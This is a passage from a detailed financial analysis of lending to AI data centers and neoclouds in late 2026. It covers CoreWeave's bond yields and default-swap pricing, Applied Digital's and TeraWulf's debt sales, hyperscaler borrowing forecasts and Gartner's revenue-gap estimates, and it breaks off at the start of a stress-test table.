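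Lenders often require a cash reserve as well. A $50 million reserve would cover a shortfall of $4.8 million a year for about ten years. If the customer left and nobody replaced it, the reserve would cover only six months of loan payments, even if the empty building cost nothing to run.

The hard part of a stress test is deciding what a downturn would do. The lender has to estimate whether the data center's customer would run out of money, and what a new customer would pay once the contract ended. If a replacement paid 30 percent less, the owner would receive $140 million and have only $52 million left for the lender, about half of what it owed. A slump in AI demand could plausibly both leave the customer without money and lower what a replacement would pay. A lender that tested only for a mild recession could miss this danger, because such a recession might not reduce the data center's cash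 at all while its customer is under contract.

Tan Teck Long, chief executive of the Singapore bank OCBC, was the only bank executive Reuters named on this subject. He told an earnings briefing on November 6 that OCBC structured its deals "to make sure that the cash flow is there". He was describing the bank's normal practice, and didn't say that it had become stricter since the selloff or had turned anyone down.

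### JPMorgan's $29 billion property category

Reuters used JPMorgan to show how much of a bank's loan book the sector can take up. At the end of September, the bank had $29 billion in loans for "other income-producing properties", a category that includes data centers. These made up 12 percent of its commercial real estate loans, second only to apartment buildings. Three years earlier, the category made up 8 percent and ranked fourth, behind apartments, industrial buildings and offices. JPMorgan declined to comment.

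The two figures imply that JPMorgan had about $242 billion of commercial property loans. If the total had been the same three years earlier, the category's 8 percent share would have been about $19 billion, and it would have grown by about $10 billion since. But a category's share can also rise because other loans shrink, and this one may have overtaken offices partly because banks have wanted fewer office loans.

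Some retellings did not distinguish data centers from the rest of the category. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), a largely AI-assisted rewrite of the Reuters report, described the whole 12 percent as data center loans. Reuters gave no separate figure for data centers. If they made up half of the category, a hypothetical share, they would account for 6 percent of JPMorgan's property loans.

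The $29 billion also excludes any loans JPMorgan has made against chips and any general loans to technology companies, because these aren't property loans. The bank may therefore have much less than $29 billion in data center property and still have large AI exposures elsewhere. These figures don't show that it had reached a limit.

### What hyperscaler bonds were telling lenders

Bond prices are a useful check on reports that rely on unnamed bankers. Seliger, the Bank of America analyst, compared the 50-basis-point rise in hyperscaler spreads during 2026 with a rise of about 20 for high-quality industrial companies without ties to AI. Investors were asking about 20 basis points more from strong companies in general, and about 30 on top of that from the hyperscalers.

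Most of this gap may have opened before the selloff. By about the end of September, hyperscaler spreads had widened by about 21 basis points more than those of investment-grade companies in general. The two comparisons use different groups of bonds, so the difference between 21 and 30 does not measure how much the gap widened in October and early November. But the comparisons suggest that investors were demanding higher spreads from hyperscalers long before the November 5 selloff.

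Spreads can also widen because companies are issuing more debt, even if investors don't think a default is more likely. In July, JPMorgan strategists attributed the hyperscalers' wider spreads to investors "trying to rationally price in an accelerating pace of issuance" (Fortune, 2026). A fund that already owns plenty of Meta bonds may want a higher yield before it buys more, even if it is certain that Meta will repay its debt. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to borrow much more in 2027, so this pressure on spreads is unlikely to disappear even if shares recover.

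The fall of Meta and SpaceX bonds below par is weaker evidence than the spreads, because bonds also lose value when government bond yields rise. For example, a hypothetical ten-year company bond sold at 100 with a 5.5 percent coupon would fall to about 93 if government yields and the company's spread both rose by half a percentage point, but only to about 96 if the spread alone rose. About half of the larger loss would come from the rise in government yields.

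Fortune had reported in mid-July, months before the November selloff, that SpaceX's bonds had sold off and were trading at levels comparable to junk bonds.

### CoreWeave's bonds

Investors were far more worried about CoreWeave. Its debt had reached $35.6 billion by the end of June, about $10 billion more than three months earlier. The yield on the bonds it sold in June rose from 9.675 percent to about 15 percent by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), which cites Reuters.

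Some of CoreWeave's bonds fell further. On October 15, unsecured bonds due in 2031 and 2032 traded as low as the mid-70s in cents on the dollar and yielded more than 16 percent, according to Mark's *CoreWeave 2031 bonds yield past 16 percent* (2026). The yield stayed above 16 percent only briefly, at least for the bond due in October 2031 (EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins*, 2026).

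A chart in Phillips and Peck's *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (2026) shows that one of CoreWeave's bonds matures in July 2032. If it pays 9.675 percent a year, the same as the yield on the June bonds, a 16 percent yield in mid-October implies a price of around 77 cents on the dollar. About 41 cents of that is for the principal due in 2032, and about 35.5 cents is for the interest due before then. With a 9 percent coupon, the price would be around 74 cents, so the assumed coupon makes little difference. Both prices are close to those that Mark reported.

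An investor who bought this bond new for $1,000 could therefore have sold it for only about $770. A buyer at that price would earn about 12.6 percent a year from interest alone. The rest of the 16 percent would come from receiving the full $1,000 in 2032, if CoreWeave pays.

If CoreWeave had to sell $1 billion of new unsecured bonds at 16 percent instead of 9.675 percent, it would pay an extra $63 million a year.

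CoreWeave's bonds were at record lows on November 4, according to Hindustan Times' *CoreWeave bonds hit record lows* (2026). Investors were reacting to the election results, and the company's shares also fell that day. Bondholders had therefore taken much of their loss before most technology shares fell in the rout on November 5.

### What the price of default insurance implies

Figures from S&P Global Market Intelligence, which The Straits Times published, put the price of a five-year credit default swap on CoreWeave at 1,267.9 basis points on November 5, its highest level up to then. At that price, a lender pays about $1.27 million a year to insure $10 million of CoreWeave's debt.

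If CoreWeave defaulted and lenders recovered 40 cents on the dollar, the insurance would pay $6 million. Five years of premiums would cost $6.3 million, so buying it makes financial sense only for someone who badly needs the protection or thinks a default is quite likely well before the five years are up.

Assuming the same 40 percent recovery, the price implies about a 21 percent chance of default each year (12.68 divided by 0.6). At that rate, CoreWeave has about a 30 percent chance of getting through five years without defaulting (0.79 to the fifth power), so the implied chance of default within five years is about 70 percent.

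This method treats each year as a single step. If a default can happen at any time, the same price implies a default risk of about 65 percent. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026) gives 68 percent for a slightly higher price of 1,314 basis points on November 25, so the rough calculation is close enough.

The assumed recovery matters more than the method.

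| Recovery in a default | Implied chance of default each year | Implied chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents on the dollar | 16% | 58% |
| 40 cents on the dollar | 21% | 70% |
| 60 cents on the dollar | 32% | 85% |

Because CoreWeave's secured lenders are repaid first, a low recovery is plausible for its unsecured bonds, which favors the lower probabilities in the table.

Even these are probably higher than the true chance of default. The seller of a credit default swap charges more than its expected loss because CoreWeave is most likely to default in a slump that also damages the seller's other AI investments, when the seller can least afford to pay. Earthquake insurers likewise charge more than their average yearly claims because the claims all arrive together.

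The price of a credit default swap also rises when many lenders buy it to hedge. In mid-October, investors were buying swaps to protect themselves against defaults by CoreWeave and Oracle, according to *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (Dimauro, 2026).

Nobody can observe how much of the price pays for these things. If half did, the remaining 6.34 percent would imply a default chance of about 10.6 percent a year, or 43 percent over five years, again assuming a 40 percent recovery. That is still very high for a company with $35.6 billion of debt.

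The rout changed the implied chance of default very little. On October 15, Mark put the price of the insurance at 1,100 to 1,200 basis points, which by the same method implies a 64 to 67 percent chance of default within five years. Three weeks later, after the election and the rout, the implied chance was 70 percent.

### Had lenders really changed their minds in a few days?

Other reporting supports Reuters's account of lenders' caution but suggests that it began earlier. On October 16, three weeks before the rout, Axios published *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects from economic reality*. In it, Mills (2026) wrote that Wall Street appeared to be hitting its limit on AI, and that financiers were starting to say openly that the spending didn't look as if it could pay off.

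Later that month, Elon Musk warned that hundreds of neoclouds could fail because they were struggling to raise new money, 金融界 reported. Musk isn't a neutral observer, because his company SpaceX borrows from many of the same investors, but bankers were describing the same shortage of money.

The clearest example of a shelved deal in the Reuters report also came before the selloff. Nebius dropped its high-yield bond in October and borrowed from Citigroup instead, so the fall in shares on November 5 can't have been the reason.

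The two sources who spoke of a change in the past few days may still have been right about a narrower change. In October, Citadel Securities expected guarantees from strong companies to support most of the neoclouds' future borrowing. If lenders were now hesitating over Google's guarantees too, their caution had spread to the deals they had considered safest. A lender can put a deal on hold in one working day, but it is much less likely that many lenders had formally lowered their limits or rewritten their lending rules in that time.

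A central bank survey would be better evidence because many banks answer the same questions. The Federal Reserve surveys senior loan officers every quarter. In its *July 2026 Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices*, banks reported basically unchanged standards for business loans in the second quarter and easier standards for commercial property loans. That fits the easy lending to data centers in the first half of the year.

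The next survey came out on November 2, three days before the rout. Banks said that companies' loan demand had weakened for the first time in more than a year, but that they had kept their standards for large and medium-sized companies roughly unchanged, according to 新华财经's *美联储信贷调查* (2026). They attributed the weaker demand mainly to companies investing less in buildings and equipment and to borrowers moving to other banks and nonbank lenders.

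The first reason is hard to reconcile with government figures, which showed business spending on equipment growing at an annual rate of 20.9 percent in the same quarter. Companies could have paid for much of that equipment with their own cash, bonds or private credit instead of bank loans, as hyperscalers and neoclouds often do.

The survey makes it unlikely that banks had tightened lending to companies in general before November. It can't show whether they had become stricter with AI borrowers alone, because its questions about business loans cover every industry. A bank that refused every data center but treated its other customers as before could still report unchanged standards. The first quarterly survey to cover the weeks after the selloff should appear in early 2027.

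## Mid-November to December 2026: who could still borrow, and at what price

In the first eight days of December 2026, CoreWeave and the developer Applied Digital sold $5.8 billion of debt for AI chips and data centers. Both companies have weak credit, and Meta was their customer. They paid more than they had for similar debt in the first half of the year but found lenders within a month of the Reuters report.

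| Date | Borrower | Financing | Customer or tenant | Status on December 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 20 | Applied Digital | Bridge loan | Meta | Signed, with repayment due from the December notes |
| November 23 | Core Scientific | Bridge loan | Not specified | Signed |
| December 3 | CoreWeave | $4.35 billion loan against chips | Meta | Priced |
| December 4 (press report) | TeraWulf | About $5 billion of bonds | Anthropic, with Google's backstop | Proposed |
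| December 8 | Applied Digital | $1.49 billion of secured notes | Meta | Priced, with closing expected around December 11 |

### Banks lend for the short term

Applied Digital returned to the high-yield bond market on December 7, after data center developers had stayed out of it for about two months, according to the Korean outlet Newspim, citing Bloomberg. The gap therefore began in early October, a month before the rout, while high-yield investors were waiting for the midterm elections.

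Banks supplied shorter loans in the meantime. Applied Digital signed a bridge loan on November 20, and Core Scientific, CoreWeave's landlord at a campus in Georgia, signed another three days later. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and TD Securities arranged Core Scientific's loan, according to Basis Desk's *Core Scientific Signs Bridge Credit Facility via Wall Street* (2026). Core Scientific clearly needed money, since its cash and debt reserves had fallen from $2.60 billion to $1.74 billion between June and September, as Scott (2026) reports in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Faces $10 Billion Financing Test*.

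Without the amounts and interest rates, these two agreements show only that large banks were still willing to sign them. A bridge loan is also not a sign of trouble in itself. Applied Digital took out one for $300 million from Goldman Sachs in May, when lending was easy, for 364 days at 2.75 percentage points over SOFR. It repaid that loan with money from its June bonds, according to Prior (2026), in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Closes $1.59B Bond Deal*.

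Applied Digital's November lenders had to wait only 18 days for the company to price the bonds that would repay them.

### CoreWeave's loan for Meta's chips

CoreWeave said on its third-quarter earnings call that its next chip loan would cover more than 90 percent of the equipment's cost and yield 7 to 7.5 percent, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Bloomberg reported on November 25 that Morgan Stanley and MUFG were preparing the loan, then expected to be $4.5 billion. The loan would buy chips that CoreWeave will run for Meta in Dalton, Georgia, according to *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026).

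By November 30 the banks were offering investors a $4.3 billion loan to CoreWeave at 3.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate (Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract*, 2026). On December 3 they priced it at $4.35 billion and 3 points over the benchmark. Investors paid 98.75 cents on the dollar, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). Scott puts the yield at about 7.4 percent.

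Banks cut the margin on a loan during a sale when orders exceed the amount on offer. 金融界 reports orders of more than $10 billion, while EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* reports more than $8 billion. The figures may come from different stages of the sale, but both are roughly double the size of the loan. The quarter-point cut saves CoreWeave about $11 million a year once it has borrowed the full amount.

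CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan from March is the natural comparison because it also relied on a Meta contract and ran for six years. The floating-rate part of that loan cost 2.25 percentage points over the benchmark. The December lenders wanted 0.75 points more, or $33 million a year on $4.35 billion. Moody's rated the December loan Baa1, one step below the March loan, which may account for some of the increase.

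CoreWeave's August loan, with its shorter customer contracts and junk rating, cost 5.5 points over the benchmark. Its December loan cost 2.5 points less, even though it came after the rout. The type of loan affected CoreWeave's costs far more than the change in the market did.

The rating also brought in more buyers. Baa1 is five steps above CoreWeave's own rating, and it allowed insurers that can buy only investment-grade debt to lend. But CoreWeave spent $14.5 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, according to Ehsan, and at that rate the $4.35 billion loan would last less than four weeks.

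### Why CoreWeave's own bonds yielded 18 percent

On the day Bloomberg reported the loan, CoreWeave's 9 percent bond due in 2031 yielded 18 percent. The day before, it had traded at 76.6 cents on the dollar, its lowest price since CoreWeave sold it in July 2025. The bond had briefly yielded a little over 16 percent in early November, so the company's unsecured credit had worsened since the Reuters report. By early December, CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 15 percent, still twice as much as the new loan.

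The two groups of lenders would fare very differently if CoreWeave failed. The chip lenders have first claim on the chips and on Meta's payments, and they receive their principal in installments. The bondholders have no collateral and don't get their principal back until 2031.

The price of default insurance gives a rough idea of how much this protection is worth. In late November it implied about a 22 percent chance of default each year, again assuming a 40 percent recovery. If the chip lenders saw the same chance of default, their 3-point margin would cover an average loss of only about 14 cents on the dollar in a default (3 divided by 0.22). They probably expect to lose even less, because part of any lender's margin pays for tying up its money.

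Meta is only the customer and doesn't guarantee the loan, so the lenders still need CoreWeave, or a replacement, to keep the machines running.

The loan could also outlast Meta's commitment. Meta's publicly disclosed order, worth up to about $14.2 billion, runs until December 14, 2031, a year before a six-year loan made in December 2026 would mature. Bloomberg didn't identify which Meta order supports the loan, so a later contract may cover the final year. If none does, and CoreWeave repays the principal evenly over the six years, it would still owe about $725 million when Meta's order ends.

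### Shares rally in late November and fall on December 4

Applied Digital's shares fell 18 percent on November 20, then rose 20 percent on Monday, November 23, as AI shares rallied and the company announced a $5.4 billion lease (Scott, *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Signs Its Biggest Lease Ever*, 2026). The two moves left the shares about 2 percent lower.

A longer rise followed. CoreWeave gained about 28 percent between November 25 and December 3, and Applied Digital gained about a third between November 24 and December 3, as calculated from prices that Scott and Ehsan report. On December 4, CoreWeave fell 12 percent and Applied Digital fell 10 percent after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed near $50 billion for about two months.

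CoreWeave priced its loan the day before this drop, and Applied Digital priced its notes two trading days after it. Applied Digital might have paid somewhat less a week earlier, but its shares closed on December 4 about 19 percent higher than on November 24, so it didn't borrow at the worst moment.

### TeraWulf plans a bond for Anthropic's Kentucky campus

On December 4 the *Financial Times* reported that TeraWulf was preparing to sell about $5 billion of high-yield bonds within days, with Morgan Stanley leading the sale. TeraWulf would add about $1 billion of its own money and build three data centers in Hawesville, Kentucky, according to The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026). Anthropic would rent all 401 megawatts.

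Anthropic agreed in July to a 20-year lease worth about $19 billion, as Chen (2026) reported in *TeraWulf signs 20-year Anthropic AI infrastructure lease worth US$19B*. If the $5 billion of bonds yielded 9.6 percent, as Applied Digital's did four days later, the interest would be about $480 million a year. The rent, which averages $950 million a year, would cover this almost twice over, before running costs and repayment of principal.

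TeraWulf expects to open the first capacity in the second half of 2027 and finish in 2028, according to Faisal (2026) in *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale*. Because the rent will take time to arrive, the company would have to pay the first year's interest, and perhaps more, out of the money it raises.

Google will back the rent until Anthropic earns an investment-grade rating. If a one-step upgrade from KBRA's June rating were enough to end that support, bondholders would lose the backing of one of the world's strongest companies and rely instead on a tenant with the lowest investment-grade rating. They would also want to know whether Google's support returns if an agency later downgrades Anthropic.

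The planned bond reportedly assumes that Anthropic will get the rating soon. Other bond investors expected a junk rating. If they are right, TeraWulf's bondholders would keep Google's backing for longer.

Shareholders seem to have valued Google's promise. On November 4, when investors were selling shares in data center developers, TeraWulf was down about 4 percent at midday, while Cipher Digital was down 18 percent and IREN 9 percent (Moadel, *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*, 2026). But one day's trading can have many causes, and bond investors had not yet priced the Kentucky project.

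### Applied Digital's costs over thirteen months

Applied Digital's bonds are the best single measure of how the market changed, because the company sold similar ones four times between November 2025 and December 2026. Each time, a subsidiary borrowed for about five years and gave the lenders first claim on nearly all of its assets.

| Priced | Amount | Campus | Coupon | Price, in cents on the dollar | Approximate yield |
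|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $2.35 billion | Polaris Forge 1, leased to CoreWeave | 9.25% | 97 | 10.0% |
| March 2026 | $2.15 billion | Polaris Forge 2 | 6.75% | 98 | 7.2% |
| June 2026 | $1.59 billion | Polaris Forge 1, leased to CoreWeave | 7.00% | 100 | 7.0% |
| December 2026 | $1.49 billion | Delta Forge 1, leased to Meta | 8.50% | 95.607 | 9.6% |

The terms of the first sale come from Lowenstein Sandler, those of the next two from company announcements (Applied Digital, March 2026; Applied Digital, June 2026), and those of the last from secwatch.observer's *Applied Digital prices $1.49B 8.500% secured notes* (2026).

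The December yield is well above the 8.5 percent coupon because investors paid less than face value for the notes. For each $1,000 of debt, an investor paid $956.07 and will receive $85 a year, then the full $1,000 in 2031. Spread over five years, the $43.93 gain adds about $8.79 a year, for a total return of $93.79 a year. That is 9.6 percent of $978, the average of the purchase price and the final repayment. Discounting each payment separately gives nearly the same yield.

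By December, Applied Digital's coupon had risen two-thirds of the way from its June level back to that of November 2025, and its yield almost nine-tenths of the way. The company will receive about $65 million less than it has to repay, before fees, and will pay $22 million more interest each year than at June's 7 percent. Over five years, the discount and the extra interest add up to about $177 million.

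Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, had told CNBC on November 18 that the company earned "yields in the low double digits from our customers" and borrowed at around 7 percent. If a building earned 11 percent, Applied Digital would keep about $60 million a year after interest on $1.49 billion of debt at 7 percent, but only $21 million at 9.6 percent.

Tenants may bear some of the increase in borrowing costs on new projects. Under the lease Applied Digital announced on November 23, the tenant pays about $2 million a year per megawatt, roughly 20 percent more than in the company's earlier leases with hyperscalers. On 150 megawatts, that is an extra $50 million a year, more than the extra cost of borrowing in December. But Applied Digital can't raise the rent in leases it has already signed, so higher yields hurt those projects most.

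### What else changed between June and December

The June and December notes are unusually easy to compare because each funds 150 megawatts of capacity, repays a bridge loan and comes with Applied Digital's promise to finish the building. The December notes yielded 2.6 percentage points more, even though they had a much stronger tenant.

Higher interest rates across the economy explain some of this, and CoreWeave's two Meta loans give a rough idea of how much. The December loan yielded about 1.5 points more than the March loan, counting the March loan's fixed-rate part. A higher margin accounts for half of the difference, and benchmark rates and the December loan's discount account for most of the rest. If rates added a similar 0.75 points to Applied Digital's costs, almost two points of its increase would remain unexplained.

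Construction risk is a plausible explanation. In June, Applied Digital was borrowing for the fourth building on a North Dakota campus where 250 of 400 megawatts were running by October. The December notes are for a building on a different campus, in Boyce, Louisiana. The company didn't publish the rent, the lease length or the date Meta will start paying (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *Applied Digital proposes $1.49 billion of notes. The cash has not arrived*).

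Until that building opens, investors depend on Applied Digital to complete it. The company generated $89.7 million of cash from operations in its 2026 fiscal year but spent $2.87 billion on capital projects. It owed $6.4 billion at the end of August.

This also helps explain why two debts with Meta behind them could price 2.2 points apart within a week. CoreWeave's loan has an investment-grade rating, and the money sits in escrow until the company buys equipment. Applied Digital's bondholders are financing a building that may take much longer to produce income.

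Applied Digital will also have many more bonds to sell. In October, JPMorgan's analysts estimated that three of its campuses still needed about $9.7 billion, including $7.8 billion of debt. The company expects to raise most of what remains in the first half of 2027, so investors have a reason to hold out for a better price. At 9.6 percent instead of 7 percent, Applied Digital would pay about $200 million more a year in interest on the $7.8 billion.

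Comparing December with September leaves out most of the summer's increase in borrowing costs. In September, CleanSpark sold bonds for a Meta-leased building at a yield of 8.25 percent, about 1.4 points less than Applied Digital paid in December. That gap may be closer to the effect of the autumn's troubles, but borrowing costs can also vary widely between developers. Galaxy Digital paid a 9.875 percent coupon in July for a CoreWeave-linked campus in Texas, a month after Applied Digital paid 7 percent for one in North Dakota.

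### Refusal, a higher price or a stronger guarantor?

Lenders as a group were still financing AI. Investors ordered about twice as much of CoreWeave's loan as was available, and Applied Digital found buyers for all $1.49 billion of its notes the day after it offered them. Some banks may have stopped lending, as Reuters reported, while others took their place. Morgan Stanley helped arrange CoreWeave's loan and Core Scientific's bridge loan, and it was due to lead TeraWulf's bond sale.

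The evidence better supports a rise in the cost of borrowing. Applied Digital paid more with Meta as its tenant than it had in June with CoreWeave, and CoreWeave paid more in December than it had in March for the same kind of loan. The increases were uneven. CoreWeave's spread over its benchmark rose by 0.75 percentage points, while Applied Digital's borrowing cost probably rose by nearly two points after allowing for changes in interest rates. Lenders charged most for the risk that a small company wouldn't finish a building.

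Lenders also preferred debts that a rich company would help to repay. Every deal with known terms relied for repayment on Meta, or on Anthropic with Google's backing. Reuters' sources had said that even guarantees from leading companies no longer satisfied some lenders, but CoreWeave's loan suggests that enough others would still accept a Meta contract. TeraWulf's bond would be a more direct test, since it relies on a Google backstop of the kind that had reportedly made lenders hesitate.

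Borrowing costs are harder to judge for companies without such a customer, because smaller neoclouds may have found no lender at all. Investors wanted an 18 percent yield to hold CoreWeave's existing unsecured bonds, but the company didn't have to sell new ones at that rate. Smaller neoclouds also risked losing help from Nvidia, their main supplier. It had become more selective about which AI cloud companies it would support, according to Prior (2026), in *Applied Digital's (NASDAQ: APLD) Financing Costs Dwarf Its Rent*. A neocloud that Nvidia turned down would have to find another guarantor or persuade lenders to rely on its own credit.

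## Late 2026 estimates of profits, spending and possible losses

By December 2026 lenders were charging more for AI debt. Whether they charged enough depends on how much data centers will earn and how many borrowers will default. The research and advisory firm Gartner expected data center owners to earn far less by 2030 than they needed, and Goldman Sachs expected the largest technology companies to borrow much more. But in a stress test by Stefan Hepp of Chicago Booth, lenders lose about a hundredth as much as shareholders.

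### Will data centers earn enough?

In October, Gartner (2026) estimated that AI data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return on their investment. Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion of AI revenue to reach them by then, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

Most of the $8.5 trillion is the cost of the buildout. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner forecasts $7.5 trillion of capital spending from 2025 through 2030. Nearly $1 trillion of that falls in 2026 and another $6 trillion in the following four years, according to *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026).

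Gartner expects revenue from AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, but it expects no more than 30 percent of such revenue to pay for the data centers and chips. The companies that sell the models and applications keep the rest. The $4.4 trillion is presumably for 2030 alone, since 30 percent of it is $1.3 trillion, well short of the $3.6 trillion Gartner gives for the whole period.

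If the 30 percent share applies throughout, Gartner's forecast implies about $12 trillion of AI revenue through 2030, which is more than the owners need. The result therefore depends heavily on how that revenue is split.

| Share of AI revenue that reaches data center owners | Owners' revenue through 2030 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent (Gartner's maximum) | $3.6 trillion | $4.9 trillion |
| 40 percent | $4.8 trillion | $3.7 trillion |
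| 50 percent | $6.0 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 71 percent | $8.5 trillion | None |

The split of AI revenue between software sellers and data center owners matters less to Google and Microsoft, which are both. They can pay for chips out of their software revenue. CoreWeave mainly rents out computing power, so it needs its customers to pay it enough of what they earn.

Gartner's test also appears to require owners to recover by 2030 nearly everything they spend by then, although chips bought that year should work for several more years. Gartner expects spending to approach $2 trillion in 2030. Without that year's purchases, the gap would still be about $3 trillion.

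A longer period doesn't close the gap, because the owners keep buying. Software Strategies Blog describes a September Gartner model in which owners need more than $14 trillion through 2032 and fall more than $6 trillion short. That implies revenue of roughly $8 trillion, over half of it in 2031 and 2032. Much of this money would arrive too late to repay loans that fall due earlier, such as CoreWeave's August loan, which matures in September 2031.

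### What the gap means for a lender

A 12 percent return is a target for owners, and lenders can be repaid in full even if owners miss it. CoreWeave's December loan yields about 7.4 percent. A data center that earned 9 percent on its cost would fail Gartner's test but could still pay interest at the CoreWeave rate. However, profit and financing costs explain only part of the gap, because the $3.6 trillion of revenue is $3.9 trillion less than the capital spending alone.

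Gartner warns that owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030 if they keep spending at their current pace. In a write-down, a company lowers the value of an asset in its accounts because it no longer expects to earn that much from it, but no cash leaves the company. Meta could write down $20 billion of chips and still pay its bondholders from advertising revenue, while a neocloud with the same chips might have nothing else to pay its bondholders with.

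Neoclouds are in more danger for this reason. Gartner predicts that more than 80 percent of them will lose their independence by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* (2026). If a hyperscaler bought a neocloud and took over its debts, bondholders would have a much stronger borrower. But if a competitor bought only the chips out of bankruptcy, unsecured bondholders might recover very little.

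Other firms have run similar tests. *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026) notes that Gartner's finding echoes a report from the consulting firm Bain. But the numbers differ widely. Software Strategies Blog lists Goldman Sachs's estimate of a $417 billion annual requirement, an older JPMorgan estimate of $650 billion a year, and Bain's estimate of a $6 trillion annual market in 2031. Some of these count only infrastructure owners' revenue, while others count the whole AI market, so they can't be averaged, and the size of a "revenue gap" depends heavily on whose revenue the forecaster counts.

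### Revenue and demand in 2026

Customers were buying as much computing power as the largest companies could supply. Channel Dive reported in the summer that Google Cloud's quarterly revenue had risen 82 percent from a year earlier to $24.8 billion. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said demand still outpaced the company's investment in capacity. Gartner (2026) forecast in August that spending on rented AI computing would grow 96 percent in 2026.

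Google Cloud's revenue of $24.8 billion a quarter is about $99 billion a year. In the same announcement, Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, about twice that revenue. The comparison is rough because Google Cloud sells more than AI and Alphabet also buys equipment for search and advertising. Alphabet's shares fell about 7 percent that day, apparently because investors doubted that even 82 percent growth justified the extra spending.

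Revenue growth at the AI companies was uneven. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew more than fivefold between November 2025 and May 2026, and similar growth at other companies could quickly make Gartner's estimate too low. But OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed near $50 billion for about two months in the autumn. Businesses were also more cautious than the AI companies had hoped. In May, Gartner (2026) found that they had little interest in using AI to change how they work and preferred small improvements in efficiency.

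Some reported demand comes from companies that invest in each other. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends $8 billion of it on the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $8 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid anything yet. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that such circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge.

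The first lenders might lose money even if demand is strong. Hepp points out in his Chicago Booth article that the fiber networks of the late 1990s became indispensable, but many of the financing arrangements behind their first owners did not survive. Similarly, a data center could be full in 2032 under a new owner who bought it for half of what the first owner borrowed.

### Why hyperscalers may borrow more while neoclouds spend less

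Goldman Sachs forecasts that hyperscalers will issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up 68 percent from its estimate of $250 billion for fiscal 2026, according to Reuters. The Bank of England has a higher estimate for 2026 and expects the hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to exceed $305 billion, or around 8 percent of all investment-grade corporate bonds, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

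The two estimates may cover different companies or different twelve-month periods. By either estimate, the hyperscalers borrowed more than twice the $120 billion that Hepp counts for 2025. The Bank of England's percentage implies a total market of about $3.8 trillion, of which $420 billion would be 11 percent. Investors who already own plenty of this debt would probably want higher yields to buy so much more.

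Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, has reportedly cut its forecast of neocloud spending for 2027 to 2030 by about 40 percent. The two forecasts are compatible because they cover different companies and measure different things.

Hyperscalers could build some of the capacity that neoclouds no longer can. Suppose companies planned to spend $100 billion on AI computing, with $80 billion from hyperscalers and $20 billion from neoclouds. If the neoclouds cut their spending by 40 percent, to $12 billion, the hyperscalers could make up the difference by spending 10 percent more. Hyperscalers are also much better able to borrow the money. In October, investment-grade technology companies paid about 6 percent on average to borrow, while one of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded more than 15 percent.

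Debt can also grow much faster than spending. Suppose a hyperscaler earns $110 billion in cash in a year, spends $150 billion on data centers and borrows the other $40 billion. If it spends $170 billion the next year and its cash earnings rise to $115 billion, it has to borrow $55 billion. Its spending rises 13 percent and its borrowing rises 38 percent. So Goldman's 68 percent increase in debt doesn't imply anything close to a 68 percent increase in construction.

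A lower spending forecast for neoclouds doesn't necessarily mean that they will spend less than they do now. If a forecaster expected spending to triple and then cut that forecast by 40 percent, the new forecast would still be for an 80 percent increase.

Construction delays would widen the difference between hyperscalers and neoclouds. UBS thought pauses could put around 30 percent of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk. A hyperscaler can wait for a permit while its other businesses bring in cash, but a neocloud may have to keep paying interest on debt for chips it has nowhere to install.

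### How much does the US economy depend on construction?

The economist Jason Furman estimated in "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026) that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom, he put the gain at about 0.6 percent.

These figures are small for such a large investment boom because most of the money goes to imports. If a US company buys $10 billion of chips made abroad, investment rises by $10 billion, but so do imports, which are subtracted when calculating GDP. AI investment's share of economic growth looks much larger before that subtraction, which helps explain why *Financing the AI boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, described the share as substantial.

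By Furman's figures, a halt in construction would hurt builders and their suppliers but would probably not cause a deep recession by itself. A fall in share prices could add about as much damage, because shareholders would feel poorer and spend less. For lenders to AI companies, a slump in AI demand is therefore a greater concern than the wider economy.

### Hepp's stress test

Hepp ran a stress test in which investors sharply mark down the debt behind AI infrastructure. He assumes that AI-related shares would lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion and calculates that lenders would then permanently lose $60 billion to $140 billion.

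| Type of debt | Amount | What would hurt lenders first |
|---|---|---|
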